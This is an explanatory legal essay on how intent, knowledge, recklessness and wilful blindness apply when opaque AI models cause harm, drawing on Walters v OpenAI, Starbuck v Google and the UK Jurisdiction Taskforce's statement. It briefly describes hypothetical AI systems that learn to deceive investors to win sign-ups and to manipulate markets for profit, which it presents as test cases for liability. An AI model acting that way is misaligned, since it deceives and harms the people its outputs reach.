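# Knowledge and intent in law when harm comes through an opaque AI model

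## Mental elements in law and the difficulty opaque models create

A mental element is the state of mind, such as intent or knowledge, that a legal rule requires for a person to be liable. Criminal lawyers call it *mens rea*, Latin for "guilty mind". Most criminal offences have a mental element, and so do some civil claims. Courts usually infer it from testimony, letters and e-mails, and from common assumptions about why people act as they do.

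Those methods work less well when harm comes through an opaque model, an AI model whose outputs even its developer cannot fully explain or predict. The developer is the company that trains a model or builds it into a product, and the deployer is the company or public body that uses an AI system in its own dealings with people. A chatbot may mislead a customer, or a trading program may distort a market, even though nobody at the developer or deployer chose the words or the trades. Liability may then depend on what particular people knew or suspected about the model beforehand.

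### The ladder of mental elements

The *Model Penal Code*, a template for criminal statutes that the American Law Institute published in 1962, contains the best-known definitions of mental elements. Many US states have borrowed from it. It has four grades of mental element, and strict liability, which ranks below them, requires none.

| Mental element | Wording in the Model Penal Code | Examples of rules that use it |
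|---|---|---|
| Purpose (intent) | The conduct or result is the person's "conscious object" | Market manipulation in US commodities law; unconstitutional discrimination by US public bodies |
| Knowledge | The person is "aware" of a circumstance, or "practically certain" of a result | Perjury; English civil claims for knowingly receiving trust property |
| Recklessness | The person "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" | Misleading statements to investors in UK law; the civil wrong of deceit |
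| Negligence | The person "should be aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk" | Causing death by careless driving in UK law; the tort of negligence, which has a lower threshold |
| Strict liability ("absolute liability" in the Code) | No mental element | Minor offences; many claims for defective products |

For AI, the important boundary is often between recklessness and negligence. Giannini and Kwik (2023), in *Negligence Failures and Negligence Fixes*, point out that the Code's definitions of the two involve the same risk and differ in whether the person was aware of it. Both definitions also require a gross deviation from proper conduct, whereas the tort of negligence requires only an ordinary lack of reasonable care. English law has no equivalent code, but since the House of Lords decided *R v G* in 2003, recklessness there has usually meant being aware of a risk and unreasonably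 taking it.

One offence can require different mental elements for different facts. Under the Code, a person knows a circumstance, such as that a statement is false, if they are aware of it, but knows a result only if they are practically certain that it will follow. If a statute does not specify a mental element, recklessness is enough, and proof of a higher mental element satisfies a requirement for a lower one.

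Legal knowledge can include more than actual knowledge, which is a person's own awareness of a fact. Some civil rules accept constructive knowledge, where the law treats a person as knowing a fact because a reasonable person would have found it out. Wilful blindness, where a person suspects a fact and deliberately avoids confirming it, may also count as knowledge.

### Why the model's own "state of mind" is irrelevant

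A legal person is a human being, company or other body that can hold rights, owe duties and appear in court in its own name. AI systems do not have this status, which is the starting point of *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, the body that recommends law reform in England and Wales. Since nobody can sue or prosecute an AI system, a court has to ask what some person or company knew or intended. Whether the model in some sense "knew" that its output was false makes no difference. For a company, rules of attribution decide whose state of mind counts as its own.

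The relevant knowledge may also be split among several parties. One firm may prepare the training data for a medical diagnostic system, another may train the model, and a contractor may adapt it before a hospital uses it. The hospital may never see the developer's test results, and complaints made to the hospital may never reach the developer.

The Law Commission considered the "potentially radical" option of giving some AI systems legal personality. This might fill gaps in liability, but it might also let developers use their systems to shield themselves from claims, and a system would need its own assets to pay a judgment against it. The Commission was not convinced that any current system was advanced enough to justify the change.

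### Three kinds of opacity

The term "black box", which lawyers often apply to AI systems, covers three separate problems: a lack of transparency about how a system was built, the difficulty of explaining it even with full access, and the unpredictability of a single output. The Law Commission distinguishes the first two. The third appears in a draft definition of AI by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), an expert group that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology. According to the law firm CMS's *UKJT consultation*, the draft treated an unpredictable link between input and output as distinct from "opacity of reasoning".

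Secrecy about how a model works mainly makes it harder to prove the developer's knowledge or recklessness. In *State v Loomis*, a Wisconsin case of 2016, a judge had relied partly on a risk score from a program called COMPAS when sentencing an offender. The program's method was a trade secret, so the offender could not examine it. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his challenge, in part because the score was not the only basis for the sentence. In a case about a developer's state of mind, secrecy hides evidence that may well exist, and a court can remedy this by ordering disclosure. But a deployer may be truly ignorant if the developer has told it nothing, and the question is then whether it was at fault, to a lesser degree, for not asking.

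**Technical inexplicability** is opacity that remains even after full disclosure. A modern model is a very large mathematical function, and the Law Commission quotes the developer Anthropic's remark that "nobody really knows how they work internally". This causes the most difficulty for rules that require a court to examine the reasons for a decision, including rules about purpose. For example, an official deciding a spousal visa application must consider the couple's relationship and ignore the applicant's hair colour. A court can ask a human official which factors mattered, but a model's account of its own reasoning may not be reliable.

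A model's opacity is much less of an obstacle to proving knowledge than to proving intent. A manager who has read a hundred complaints about a chatbot knows that it gives false answers, even if nobody can explain why. Some commentators also see a double standard in requiring an explanation of a model's inner workings, since nobody examines a person's synapses to establish their motives.

Being unable to predict a single output is different from being unable to explain the model. A credit-scoring model can be impossible to explain and still return the same score for the same application every time, while a lottery machine is easy to explain even though nobody can predict the next ball. Unpredictability undermines knowledge of the particular event. A company can hardly be aware that a given message is false, or practically certain that a given injury will follow, if it could not have said what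 the system would do next. Unpredictability is less of an obstacle to finding recklessness, because awareness of a risk can be enough.

Sources disagree about how well negligence law handles harm caused by opaque models. The Law Commission imagines a household robot that injures an infant while cleaning, after harming nobody in an enormous number of tests. In the tort of negligence, even a very small risk can be reasonably foreseeable, and a defendant need not have foreseen the exact mechanism. The defendants in this example might still escape liability, but on the ground that they had taken all reasonable precautions. Giannini and Kwik are less confident about criminal negligence. They use the term "negligence failures" for cases in which it is hard to identify a person to blame on the basis of awareness, foreseeability and risk-taking. They see no such gap when someone deliberately uses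 AI to commit a crime, because the system is then simply a tool, although prosecutors may still struggle to prove intent.

### The investor example

The Law Commission tests these ideas against section 89 of the *Financial Services Act 2012*, an offence that carries up to seven years in prison. The section has two mental elements. The person must know that a statement is false or misleading in a material respect, or be reckless as to whether it is. The person must also intend the statement to induce someone to enter into an investment agreement (or to take certain related steps), or be reckless as to whether it may do so. Dishonestly concealing material facts is an alternative to making a false statement.

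In the example, a company hands all its communications with investors to an autonomous AI system. The system learns that people are more likely to sign agreements if it makes false statements about the company's investment products, and it starts making them. It writes and sends every message itself, and no employee reads them.

A prosecutor cannot charge the system and so turns to the company. The prosecutor must first show that the company "made" the statements, which the Law Commission assumes. Inducement should also be fairly easy to show, although the Commission says little about it, because a company writes to potential investors largely to get them to invest.

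The first difficulty in the case is establishing knowledge of falsity. The employees knew that the system was sending messages, but not what any particular message contained, let alone that it was false. A court therefore has no individual whose knowledge it could treat as the company's. Concealment fails for a similar reason, because nobody can dishonestly hide a fact they have not discovered.

The prosecutor could still try to prove recklessness, which requires that the company was aware of a risk that the system would send false statements and that taking that risk was unreasonable. The Law Commission thinks both may be hard to prove. The company might not have foreseen this behaviour, or the way it developed and trained the system might have made the risk look too remote to worry about. If the prosecutor can prove neither knowledge nor recklessness, there is no offence, even though investors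 signed agreements because of false statements.

The company's position on awareness looks weaker than the Commission suggests. Elsewhere in the same paper, the Commission says it is well known that AI systems produce false information, and that lawyers must check every authority a language model gives them. A company that lets such a model write to investors unsupervised would struggle to show that nobody had thought it might make a false statement. The wording of section 89 covers false statements whatever their cause, so the prosecutor arguably need not prove that anyone foresaw the system learning to deceive. Reasonableness is harder to judge, and would probably depend on how thoroughly the company had tested the system and how easily an employee could have sampled the messages.

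### Bathaee's argument that intent and causation fail

Bathaee (2018) argues in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* that black-box AI threatens tests of intent and causation throughout American law, because those tests depend on evidence of human behaviour. Lawyers can cross-examine people and read their e-mails for evidence of intent, but a model's conduct may reveal nothing about what its designer wanted.

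Bathaee's main example is a trading program built from deep neural networks. Its designer gives it market data, news feeds, a Twitter account and the sole goal of making a profit. The program starts reposting news articles around the time of its trades and placing orders that it quickly withdraws. Then a share it often trades collapses, the program profits, and investors sue for manipulation and false statements. The designer replies that the reposting was a surprise and that nobody told the program to place orders and then withdraw them. If the investors must prove that the designer intended to distort the price, they will almost always lose.

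Opaque models also make it hard to apply rules that examine the basis for a decision. Suppose a bank uses a model to value the houses behind its mortgage-backed securities. US securities law treats a valuation as an opinion, which can mislead investors if the bank leaves out important facts about how it reached that opinion. An investor who suspects that the model gave too little weight to floor area may be unable to show it. Bathaee adds that some claims require evidence of intent at the outset, so a court may dismiss them before any expert has examined the model.

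How severe the problem is depends on how opaque the model is. With what Bathaee calls a strong black box, nobody can work out which inputs mattered, even afterwards. With a weak black box, people can roughly rank the inputs by importance, but the ranking may not show which of them decided a particular case. Opacity also creates a problem for causation. American courts generally limit liability in negligence to harm that a reasonable person could have foreseen, and Bathaee reasons that if a model's creator cannot foresee its effects, a reasonable person cannot either.

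Bathaee proposes a sliding scale based on how autonomously the model acts. If the model only assists a human decision-maker, liability should depend mainly on that person's intent. If it acts autonomously, liability should be easier to establish, and poor design or weak constraints should count heavily against the defendant.

The diagnosis is persuasive for rules that require purpose, but it goes too far as a general account. In the trading example, Bathaee treats intent as the only mental state that counts for securities fraud. Federal appeals courts also accept a form of recklessness, as the Supreme Court noted in *Tellabs v Makor* in 2007, and a designer who gave a profit-seeking program a public account with no limits on its use would be more exposed to a claim of recklessness. The argument about foreseeability is also hard to reconcile with the Law Commission's robot example, where a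 general risk of injury was foreseeable although nobody could explain the accident.

The UKJT took a far more optimistic view of English law in its final statement of July 2026, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. According to the law firm Freshfields, it concluded that existing law can generally deal with harm from AI without a new liability regime. This conflicts with Bathaee less than it seems to, because the statement concerns non-deliberate harm in private law. Where there is no contract, negligence often decides such cases, according to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*, whereas Bathaee's best examples involve mental states more demanding than negligence.

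Even where proof fails, the Law Commission warns against assuming that the law is defective. People and companies already cause much harm for which nobody is liable, and the Commission asks whether a particular gap is unsatisfactory given the purposes of civil and criminal liability. Its *Fourteenth programme of law reform* (2025) has ten projects, including product liability for emerging technologies and automated decisions by public bodies, but no general review of mental elements in cases involving AI.

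In the investor example, the answer may depend on why nobody knew the statements were false. If the company had tested its system carefully and had no reason for suspicion, it ought to be acquitted of an offence that requires knowledge or recklessness. The investors might still have claims in contract or negligence, which do not require proof that anyone knew. An acquittal is much harder to defend if the company never checked the system.

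## Knowing that a model sometimes fails and knowing of a particular harm

The staff in the investor example had general knowledge of the risk of false statements, but no specific knowledge that any one message was false. General knowledge is awareness that a model sometimes produces falsehoods or dangerous advice. Specific knowledge is awareness of a particular harmful output or victim. Nearly every developer has general knowledge, and many publish warnings to users about these failures. Specific knowledge is much rarer, because nobody reads most outputs before they reach the user.

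Many legal rules require specific knowledge because they define the wrong by reference to one statement or one act. To commit perjury, a witness must know that the testimony is false, not just that human memory is unreliable. The requirement also has a practical reason, since someone who knows that a given statement is false can withhold it, while someone who knows only that a small fraction of statements will be false must either reduce the fraction or shut the service down. The US Supreme Court made a similar distinction for accessories in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), where platforms' general knowledge that terrorists used their services was not enough to make them liable for a particular attack.

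The rules for American lawyers forbid them to "knowingly" make a false statement to a court. Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices*, argue that a lawyer who cites a case invented by a chatbot usually breaches the duties of competence and diligence at first, and breaks the rule against false statements only by standing by the citation after learning, or receiving strong notice, that it is false.

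### Walters v. OpenAI

The leading American case on AI defamation began on 3 May 2023. Frederick Riehl, who edited a gun-rights website and sat on the board of the Second Amendment Foundation, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit that the foundation had just filed against the attorney general of Washington State. ChatGPT summarised it accurately when Riehl pasted in extracts. He then opened a new conversation and supplied only a link. ChatGPT responded that it could not open documents on the internet. When Riehl entered the link again, it produced a summary describing embezzlement by an unnamed treasurer. On the next attempt, it named the treasurer as Mark Walters, a radio host who had never held that post.

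Riehl published nothing, but Walters still sued OpenAI. Riehl had established within about an hour and a half that the story was false, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary, *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025).

OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) relied heavily on the company's warnings. A line beneath the text box read "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". The terms of use, which Riehl had accepted twice, included an instruction to check the accuracy of outputs. ChatGPT had also responded that its knowledge ended in September 2021, long before the lawsuit. Riehl admitted that he had seen it produce "flat-out fictional" answers before.

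Neither side gave a figure in its brief for how often ChatGPT made such errors. OpenAI's expert testified that all the major language models could hallucinate, meaning produce plausible but false text, and that OpenAI had gone to great lengths to reduce the problem. The expert also said that nobody could predict and prevent every error, and that a developer could not feasibly check answers for accuracy as the model generated them. Riehl and Walters entered the same prompts the next day and could not reproduce the false story. OpenAI also pointed out that no evidence showed that any of its employees knew of the output before Walters sued.

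Walters (2025), in *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*, argued that the evidence proved his case because OpenAI knew that ChatGPT invented facts and kept it running. OpenAI's chief executive had said that he trusted ChatGPT's answers "the least of anybody on Earth". Walters compared the company to a neighbourhood gossip who admits that a story may be untrue but repeats it anyway.

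Judge Tracie Cason granted summary judgment to OpenAI on 19 May 2025, which ended the case without a trial. She gave three independent grounds: a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, Walters conceded that he had suffered no harm, and he could not prove that OpenAI was at fault.

Walters had to prove at least negligence, which Georgia courts measure against what a reasonable publisher in the defendant's position would have done. He offered no evidence of that standard. He mainly argued that releasing ChatGPT while knowing that it would hallucinate was negligent in itself. Cason replied that this "would impose a standard of strict liability, not negligence", as quoted in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (Goldman, 2025). Under Walters's argument, a developer would be liable for every error its language model made, however much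 care it took. Cason also found that OpenAI had used reasonable care, citing its warnings and its "industry-leading efforts" to reduce errors, as reported in Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response*.

Walters was also a public figure, at least on gun rights, so the US Constitution required him to prove "actual malice" by clear and convincing evidence. Actual malice means that the publisher knew the statement was false or was aware that it was probably false. Cason found no evidence that anyone at OpenAI "had any way of knowing" that Riehl's output would probably be false. AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025) explains that a general possibility of error did not amount to awareness about "the specific challenged output itself".

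Recklessness is narrower under the actual malice standard than under the Model Penal Code. The publisher must have thought that the particular statement was likely to be false, so general knowledge of a small error rate will almost never be enough.

That follows established defamation law, but if no employee reads an AI model's output before the user does, no employee can suspect that it is false, and a public figure could almost never win a claim over the first time it appears. OpenAI came close to accepting this in its brief, calling it "highly unlikely" that Walters could ever meet the standard for computer output. Walters objected that companies would then be free to release such a machine "with impunity".

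The finding on negligence may matter less to later cases. Walters called no expert, so nobody tested whether OpenAI could easily have prevented the error, for instance by making ChatGPT always refuse to summarise a page it could not open. Goldman notes that relying on industry practice is also a problem because a market leader such as OpenAI largely sets the standard by which a court will judge it. The decision also comes from a trial court, so other courts need not follow it.

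### Later rulings and the effect of notice

The simplest way to give a developer specific knowledge of a false output is to complain about it. The law firm Benesch advises claimants that it is hard to win a case over a single hallucination, and that repeated false outputs, prior notice and a failure to correct the errors make a case stronger.

The main American test of that advice is *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, a claim by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck. He alleges that he complained publicly in December 2023 that Google's chatbot Bard was linking him to a white supremacist, and that a Google employee contacted him the same day. He complained again in February 2024, and sent letters that reached Google's legal department in July and August 2025. He is suing over 22 outputs from between 14 August and 17 October 2025, most of which accuse him of sexual offences or other crimes. Google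 moved to dismiss the claim, arguing among other things that he had not alleged facts that could show actual malice. On 24 July 2026 a Delaware judge denied the motion in full (Adams, 2026).

Starbuck has therefore got further than Walters on fault only in a limited sense. A Georgia court also refused to dismiss Walters's claim, in January 2024, but he lost once the court examined the evidence. Delaware's rules are unusually permissive at this stage, as Volokh and Bambauer discuss in *Can AI Libel You?*. The judge had to assume that Starbuck's factual allegations were true and ask whether success was reasonably conceivable. Google also assumed, for the motion, that an AI output can be defamatory. The ruling is therefore weak evidence that notice changes the final result.

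Even if Starbuck proves that Google received every complaint, the parties will dispute what Google learned from them. The complaint of December 2023 concerned an alleged link to a white supremacist, whereas the later outputs included an invented conviction over a shooting. The court had not seen the 2025 letters and did not know which false statements, if any, they identified. A complaint about one falsehood shows a company that its model's answers about that person are unreliable, though not which falsehood the model will produce next. Walters had no comparable evidence. If Google's models kept producing falsehoods about Starbuck at a high rate after he complained, a jury might reasonably infer that somebody at Google knew the next answer would probably be false too.

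Starbuck also alleges that Google's AI admitted to having a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google executives dislike. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) describes this second argument as a "sensational" theory of actual malice. The admission looks like poor evidence of what anyone at Google knew or wanted, because a model that can invent a criminal record can also invent a confession.

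Notice also preceded a ruling against Google in Germany in 2026. The Regional Court of Munich temporarily barred the company from repeating false claims that linked two publishers to scams. The claims had appeared in its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. According to Moody's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026), the publishers had sent a cease-and-desist letter and Google had not responded appropriately. The letter probably did not decide the case, because the court held Google directly responsible for the overviews as its own content. German courts can also generally order a defendant to stop repeating a statement regardless of what the defendant knew when it first appeared. MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims* (2026) reported that Google was contesting the ruling by mid-June.

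### The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce on false statements

English courts have not yet developed a comparable body of cases, so the UKJT's statement of July 2026, though not binding, is the most detailed guide to how they might respond. Under it, how much a person must know about an AI-generated statement depends on the type of claim.

Deceit is the most demanding claim. The claimant must prove that the defendant made a false statement without believing it to be true, and intended someone to act on it. According to A&O Shearman's summary, *AI liability*, the UKJT thinks a human must have had the necessary knowledge, belief or recklessness about the statement's falsity. That person need not have reviewed each output, but people must have been sufficiently involved in setting the communication's parameters or objectives, or in deploying the system. Slaughter and May describes the threshold as sufficient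 knowledge of the representation's parameters, together with an intention that others act on it, or recklessness as to its truth.

An insurer might instruct its chatbot to assure customers that a policy covers floods, knowing that it does not. On the UKJT's approach, the insurer could be liable in deceit for thousands of messages that no employee has read. The company in the investor example gave no such instruction, so its investors would probably have to prove recklessness, which in deceit means making a statement without caring whether it is true. A company that discovered its chatbot was often wrong, and left it running because the errors increased sales, might be reckless in this sense.

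For **negligent misstatement**, the first difficulty is deciding who made the statement. The UKJT thinks that the developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to be making statements to a chatbot's users, but a business that presents a chatbot as speaking with its authority probably is. A provider that labels outputs as AI-generated and disclaims any review of them is less exposed to liability, though it may still imply something about the tool's testing or accuracy.

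Once a court has identified a responsible party, the claimant need not prove that anyone knew the answer was false. Slaughter and May reports that the UKJT would look for carelessness in the design, testing and deployment of the system. A defendant's knowledge that the system sometimes fails can then count against it. In the UKJT's example of a tool for reading medical scans, the developer may owe a duty of care if it knew, or should have known, that errors were likely to exist, go unnoticed by radiologists and cause harm.

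The UKJT compares the developer of a general-purpose model to a knife manufacturer, which knows that some customers will use its knives in violent crimes but is not normally responsible for those crimes. A&O Shearman doubts the analogy because misusing an AI model could cause far more serious and widespread harm.

English law differs most from American law on **defamation**. An English claimant generally does not have to prove that the publisher knew a statement was false or was careless about whether it was. A person's knowledge matters mainly in deciding whether they published the statement at all. In its draft, the UKJT asked whether the creator of an autonomous system was a "primary" or "secondary" publisher, but in the final version it asks who "participated in, or authorised" the publication, as Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains. A party is more likely to qualify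 if it reviews the output manually or deliberately uses AI to publish statements to the public in the course of its business. A company that runs an automated news site could therefore be a publisher without knowing what any article contained.

Walters would probably have lost in England too, though for a different reason. The Defamation Act 2013 requires serious harm to reputation, as Tedone (2026) notes in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*. A claimant would struggle to show such harm from a statement that reached only one person, who did not believe it.

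### When harm to somebody is nearly certain

General knowledge that a model sometimes fails becomes harder to dismiss as the model's use grows. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer once in every 10 million conversations and holds 2 billion conversations a week. It would give an average of 200 harmful answers a week. If the failures are independent, the weekly count follows a Poisson distribution and would fall between 172 and 228 in about 95% of weeks. The chance of a week with no harmful answers is *e*⁻²⁰⁰, or roughly 1 in 10⁸⁷, even though the chance that any conversation chosen in advance will go wrong is only 1 in 10 million.

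The developer does not need to know the rate precisely. Even if the true rate were a hundred times lower, the developer could expect about 104 harmful answers a year.

Whether the developer meets the Model Penal Code's test of practical certainty depends on how one describes the result. It is practically certain that some user will receive a harmful answer, but far from certain that a particular user will. The argument that the developer has knowledge is weaker for offences based on false statements, where the defendant must be aware that the specific statement is false. A newspaper editor, for example, may be sure that this year's articles will contain some errors while believing that each article is accurate.

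In "Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed" (2012), the American law professor Kenneth Simons contrasts knowing that an act will harm a particular victim with knowing that an activity will very probably harm someone. He gives a qualified defence of the law's view that the first kind of knowledge is usually much more culpable. A construction company may be able to predict that some workers will be seriously injured on a large project, even with reasonable precautions, but the law does not ordinarily treat it as having knowingly injured them. The law would treat the company very differently if it went ahead knowing that one identified worker would be hurt.

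The best argument for calling this knowledge is that the law does not usually require an identified victim. Someone who throws a grenade into a crowd knows that people will die, even without knowing who. A low risk to each person does not always matter either. If someone poisons one bottle in a batch of 10 million and the whole batch is sold, few people would accept the excuse that each customer was almost certainly safe. A developer also seems to have a weak case for insisting that a court consider the harm from each conversation separately when it adds up its revenue across billions of them.

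But the poisoner differs from the developer in ways unrelated to certainty. The poisoner has no legitimate purpose and could remove the danger by leaving the bottle alone, whereas the developer provides a useful service and may be unable to remove the last few errors. This difference matters for recklessness, which requires that the risk be unjustifiable. The Code's definition of knowledge has no such requirement, so even a developer that had taken every reasonable precaution would "know" of the harm.

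Counting expected harms would also make knowledge depend on the size of the service and the period chosen. The figures below all use a failure rate of 1 in 10 million.

| Conversations a week | Expected harmful answers a week | Chance of at least one in a week | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0.002 | 0.2% | 10% |
| 2 million | 0.2 | 18% | More than 99.99% |
| 2 billion | 200 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

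A user faces the same risk in each conversation with any of these services. It would be odd if the largest developer caused harm knowingly and the smallest did not, when both had taken the same care. The middle service would also count as having knowledge if its conversations were considered over a year, but not over a week.

It is better to treat a near-certainty of some harm as evidence of recklessness or negligence than as knowledge of each harm. The number of injuries still matters to both. A precaution that would be too expensive if it prevented one injury a year may be plainly worthwhile if it prevents 200 a week, and a developer that rejected it after seeing the figures would struggle to justify the risk.

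A developer comes much closer to specific knowledge when it can say where the failures occur. Suppose it finds that 150 of the 200 weekly failures come from 300 conversations about combining two particular medicines. The overall failure rate is still 1 in 10 million, but the model gives a harmful answer in half of the conversations on that subject. Nobody has seen the next such answer, but the developer knows that it is as likely as not to be harmful and can block the subject without closing the whole service.

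Better predictions of failure could have the same effect. Restrepo and colleagues calculate the step at which a model's output changes from sound legal reasoning to invented cases. They use a highly simplified model with values assigned to four types of text, so their calculation does not show that a developer could predict a false answer from a commercial system. For now, a developer is more likely to find clusters of failures by testing its models and reading complaints, and a developer that does neither may never learn about them.

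## Deliberately not finding out

Courts may treat wilful blindness, which means deliberately not confirming a suspicion, as knowledge. A developer therefore cannot always avoid liability under a rule that requires knowledge by refusing to test its model. Without this doctrine, anyone could arrange a defence of ignorance in advance. The doctrine does not cover carelessness, however gross, or a developer that suspects nothing.

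### The American tests

The US Supreme Court set out the leading test in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent dispute about deep fryers. The French company SEB had patented a fryer that stayed cool on the outside. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer owned by Global-Tech, bought one in Hong Kong, where SEB's fryers had no US patent markings. It copied everything except the cosmetic features. Pentalpha hired a lawyer to check whether its fryer infringed any patents, but did not tell him that it had copied SEB's. The lawyer missed the patent and gave a favourable opinion, and Pentalpha began supplying the American company Sunbeam.

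SEB claimed that Pentalpha had induced Sunbeam to infringe the patent, which required proof that Pentalpha knew of the infringement. No direct evidence showed that Pentalpha had heard of the patent before SEB sued Sunbeam, but the Court held that wilful blindness was enough. According to the opinion, as published by FindLaw, the defendant must personally believe the fact is highly likely to be true and must "take deliberate actions to avoid learning of that fact". The Court could think of no reason for Pentalpha's chief executive not to inform the lawyer except to prepare a plausible denial.

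The lower court had relied on Pentalpha's "deliberate indifference" to a known risk. The Supreme Court rejected that standard because a known risk may fall well short of a high probability, and indifference involves no effort to stay ignorant. A developer that knows its model might have a defect and does nothing about it is therefore not wilfully blind under *Global-Tech*. It may still be reckless, and a developer that overlooked the risk may be negligent.

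Simons (2022), in *The Willful Blindness Doctrine*, describes wilful blindness as "recklessness plus", meaning that the person is aware of a risk and also has a culpable reason for not finding out more. Someone who could not have found out, or could have done so only by risking their own safety, may be reckless but is not wilfully blind. In *United States v. Heredia* (2007), for example, a driver said that she first suspected there were drugs in her car when she was on a highway where she could not safely stop. Simons adds that courts have applied the doctrine to existing facts, such as the contents of a car, and not to future results. On that approach, a developer could be wilfully blind to a defect in its model, but not to the injuries it later causes.

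Justice Kennedy dissented in *Global-Tech*, arguing that wilful blindness is not knowledge and that judges should not extend a statute by analogy. He also thought the doctrine was often unnecessary, because a jury can infer actual knowledge from a person's efforts to avoid the evidence. An e-mail cancelling a safety test might persuade a jury that the sender already knew what the test would find.

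Under the *Model Penal Code*, a person knows a fact if they are "aware of a high probability of its existence", unless they actually believe that it does not exist. Unlike the previous rule, this one does not require any effort to stay ignorant. The Delaware Code's *Knowledge of high probability* (2025) has almost identical wording, but Missouri left the rule out of its criminal code. In *State v. Nations*, a case reproduced by Open Casebook, a Missouri court therefore required proof that the defendant was actually aware that a child was under 17.

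In *Criminally Ignorant* (2019), the legal philosopher Alexander Sarch argues that the Code's rule is both too wide and too narrow. Suppose a traveller thinks there is a 60% chance that a suitcase contains drugs but has no feasible way to check. The traveller is only reckless, yet the rule may treat this as knowledge. A traveller who puts the chance at 30–40% and deliberately refuses to look inside is wilfully ignorant in Sarch's view, but the rule does not cover this case.

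### Blind-eye knowledge and constructive knowledge in England

The main English authority is the House of Lords' *Manifest Shipping Company Ltd v Uni-Polaris Shipping Company Ltd (Star Sea)* (2001). In May 1990, a fire broke out in the engine room of a cargo ship, the *Star Sea*. The master waited about two and a half hours before using the carbon dioxide system, which failed to put the fire out. The insurers refused to pay, arguing that the owners had sent an unseaworthy ship to sea and turned a blind eye to the master's incompetence and to defective dampers. The insurers lost because the trial judge had not found that anyone whose state of mind counted as the owners' had suspected either problem. Lord Clyde said that blind-eye knowledge required "a suspicion of a truth about which you do not want to know" and a refusal to investigate it.

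The suspicion must also have a firm basis and concern specific facts, as the Court of Appeal confirmed in *Stanford International Bank v. HSBC* (2021). Stanford was the vehicle for a Ponzi scheme and collapsed owing more than $5 billion. Its liquidators accused HSBC, one of its bankers, of dishonestly assisting the fraud by ignoring warning signs. The court struck out the claim because the liquidators could not allege that anyone at HSBC had suspected a Ponzi scheme and decided not to ask about it. Their allegation amounted to "gross neglect on a grand scale", which is not dishonesty. A developer's general belief that all large models have hidden flaws would probably be too vague to count.

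English criminal law has a doctrine similar to the one in *Global-Tech*. *Knowledge by Any Other Name*, a response to Sarch's book, cites *Westminster City Council v Croyalgrange* (1986) as the leading authority. The English test may be slightly easier to satisfy in one respect, because a conscious decision not to ask questions is enough. In *Global-Tech*, the US Supreme Court required "active efforts" to avoid the truth, although some American appeals courts have accepted an intentional failure to investigate.

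Constructive knowledge does not require suspicion. The liquidators' other claim against HSBC relied on a rule that a bank must not carry out a payment order while it has reasonable grounds for believing the order is an attempt to steal the customer's money. Bankers who missed every warning sign could break that rule without being dishonest. Similarly, a developer that never opens its complaints inbox may have constructive knowledge of a defect reported there. This helps a claimant only if constructive knowledge is enough under the legal rule in question.

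In *The Gloria* (1935), another shipping case, Branson J drew the same line between avoiding the truth and failing to look for it. Shipowners might be treated as knowing that their ship was unseaworthy if they had reason to believe it was and deliberately avoided an examination, but not if they merely failed to take precautions.

### Sarch's theory of culpable ignorance

Sarch asks why the law should treat people as knowing things they do not know. In his main example, the chief executive of a car company correctly suspects that managers are falsifying emissions tests. Advisers offer to investigate, but the executive tells them to spend the money on the new headquarters and never to mention the matter again. Courts usually justify convicting such a person by saying that wilful ignorance is as culpable as knowledge, but Sarch thinks this is true only in some cases.

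Sarch holds that a person is culpable to the extent that their conduct shows too little regard for other people's legally protected interests. Anyone who suspects that their conduct will endanger those interests has a duty to take reasonable steps to find out. Someone who deliberately fails to do so and then goes ahead does wrong both by staying ignorant and by taking the risk. Together, these wrongs can show as little regard for the potential victims as knowingly harming them would, especially if the person could easily have found out and had no good reason not to.

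The last condition matters for developers, who often have to choose between releasing a useful product and testing it longer. Sarch describes a drug manufacturer that decides not to study a suspected risk to a few patients because the delay would deprive many others of an effective treatment. Even if that decision is wrong, it is close enough to justified that the manufacturer is less culpable than one that knows some patients will suffer severe harm. A developer could make a similar argument for skipping a lengthy test of a medical model, but not for skipping one that would take an afternoon.

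The main objection to Sarch's argument is that it would count too many cases of recklessness as knowledge. In *Review of Alexander Sarch's Criminally Ignorant*, Agule illustrates this with a variation on *United States v. Jewell*, in which a man agreed to drive a stranger's car from Tijuana into the United States with 110 pounds of marijuana hidden inside. In Agule's version, the man drives more than 100 kilometres to the border and repeatedly thinks that the car probably contains drugs, but he has no way of finding them. He has many chances to stop, so his conduct may show as little regard for the law as that of someone who knows about the drugs. Yet he has not chosen to remain ignorant, and it seems wrong to convict him of a crime that requires knowledge. Agule suspects that anyone justifying the doctrine must explain more fully what is special about avoiding knowledge.

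This is a strong objection to adding up two wrongs, but it does not show that people should benefit from ignorance they have chosen. Greenberg offers a simpler explanation in *Review of Criminally Ignorant*, which is that ignorance excuses people only when it explains what they did. A shopkeeper who buys suspiciously cheap trainers without asking where they came from does so to make a profit, not because he is unaware that they are stolen. On this view, it is also useful to ask whether a developer that cancelled a test would have released the model even if it had known the result.

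Other critics object mainly to how courts apply the principle. Agule notes that someone in Jewell's position could be surprised to learn that "knowledge" in a statute includes suspicion. Simons supports the doctrine in theory, but thinks courts should narrow it considerably or, preferably, stop using it until research shows that they can apply it accurately and fairly.

### Bridges and the duty to inquire

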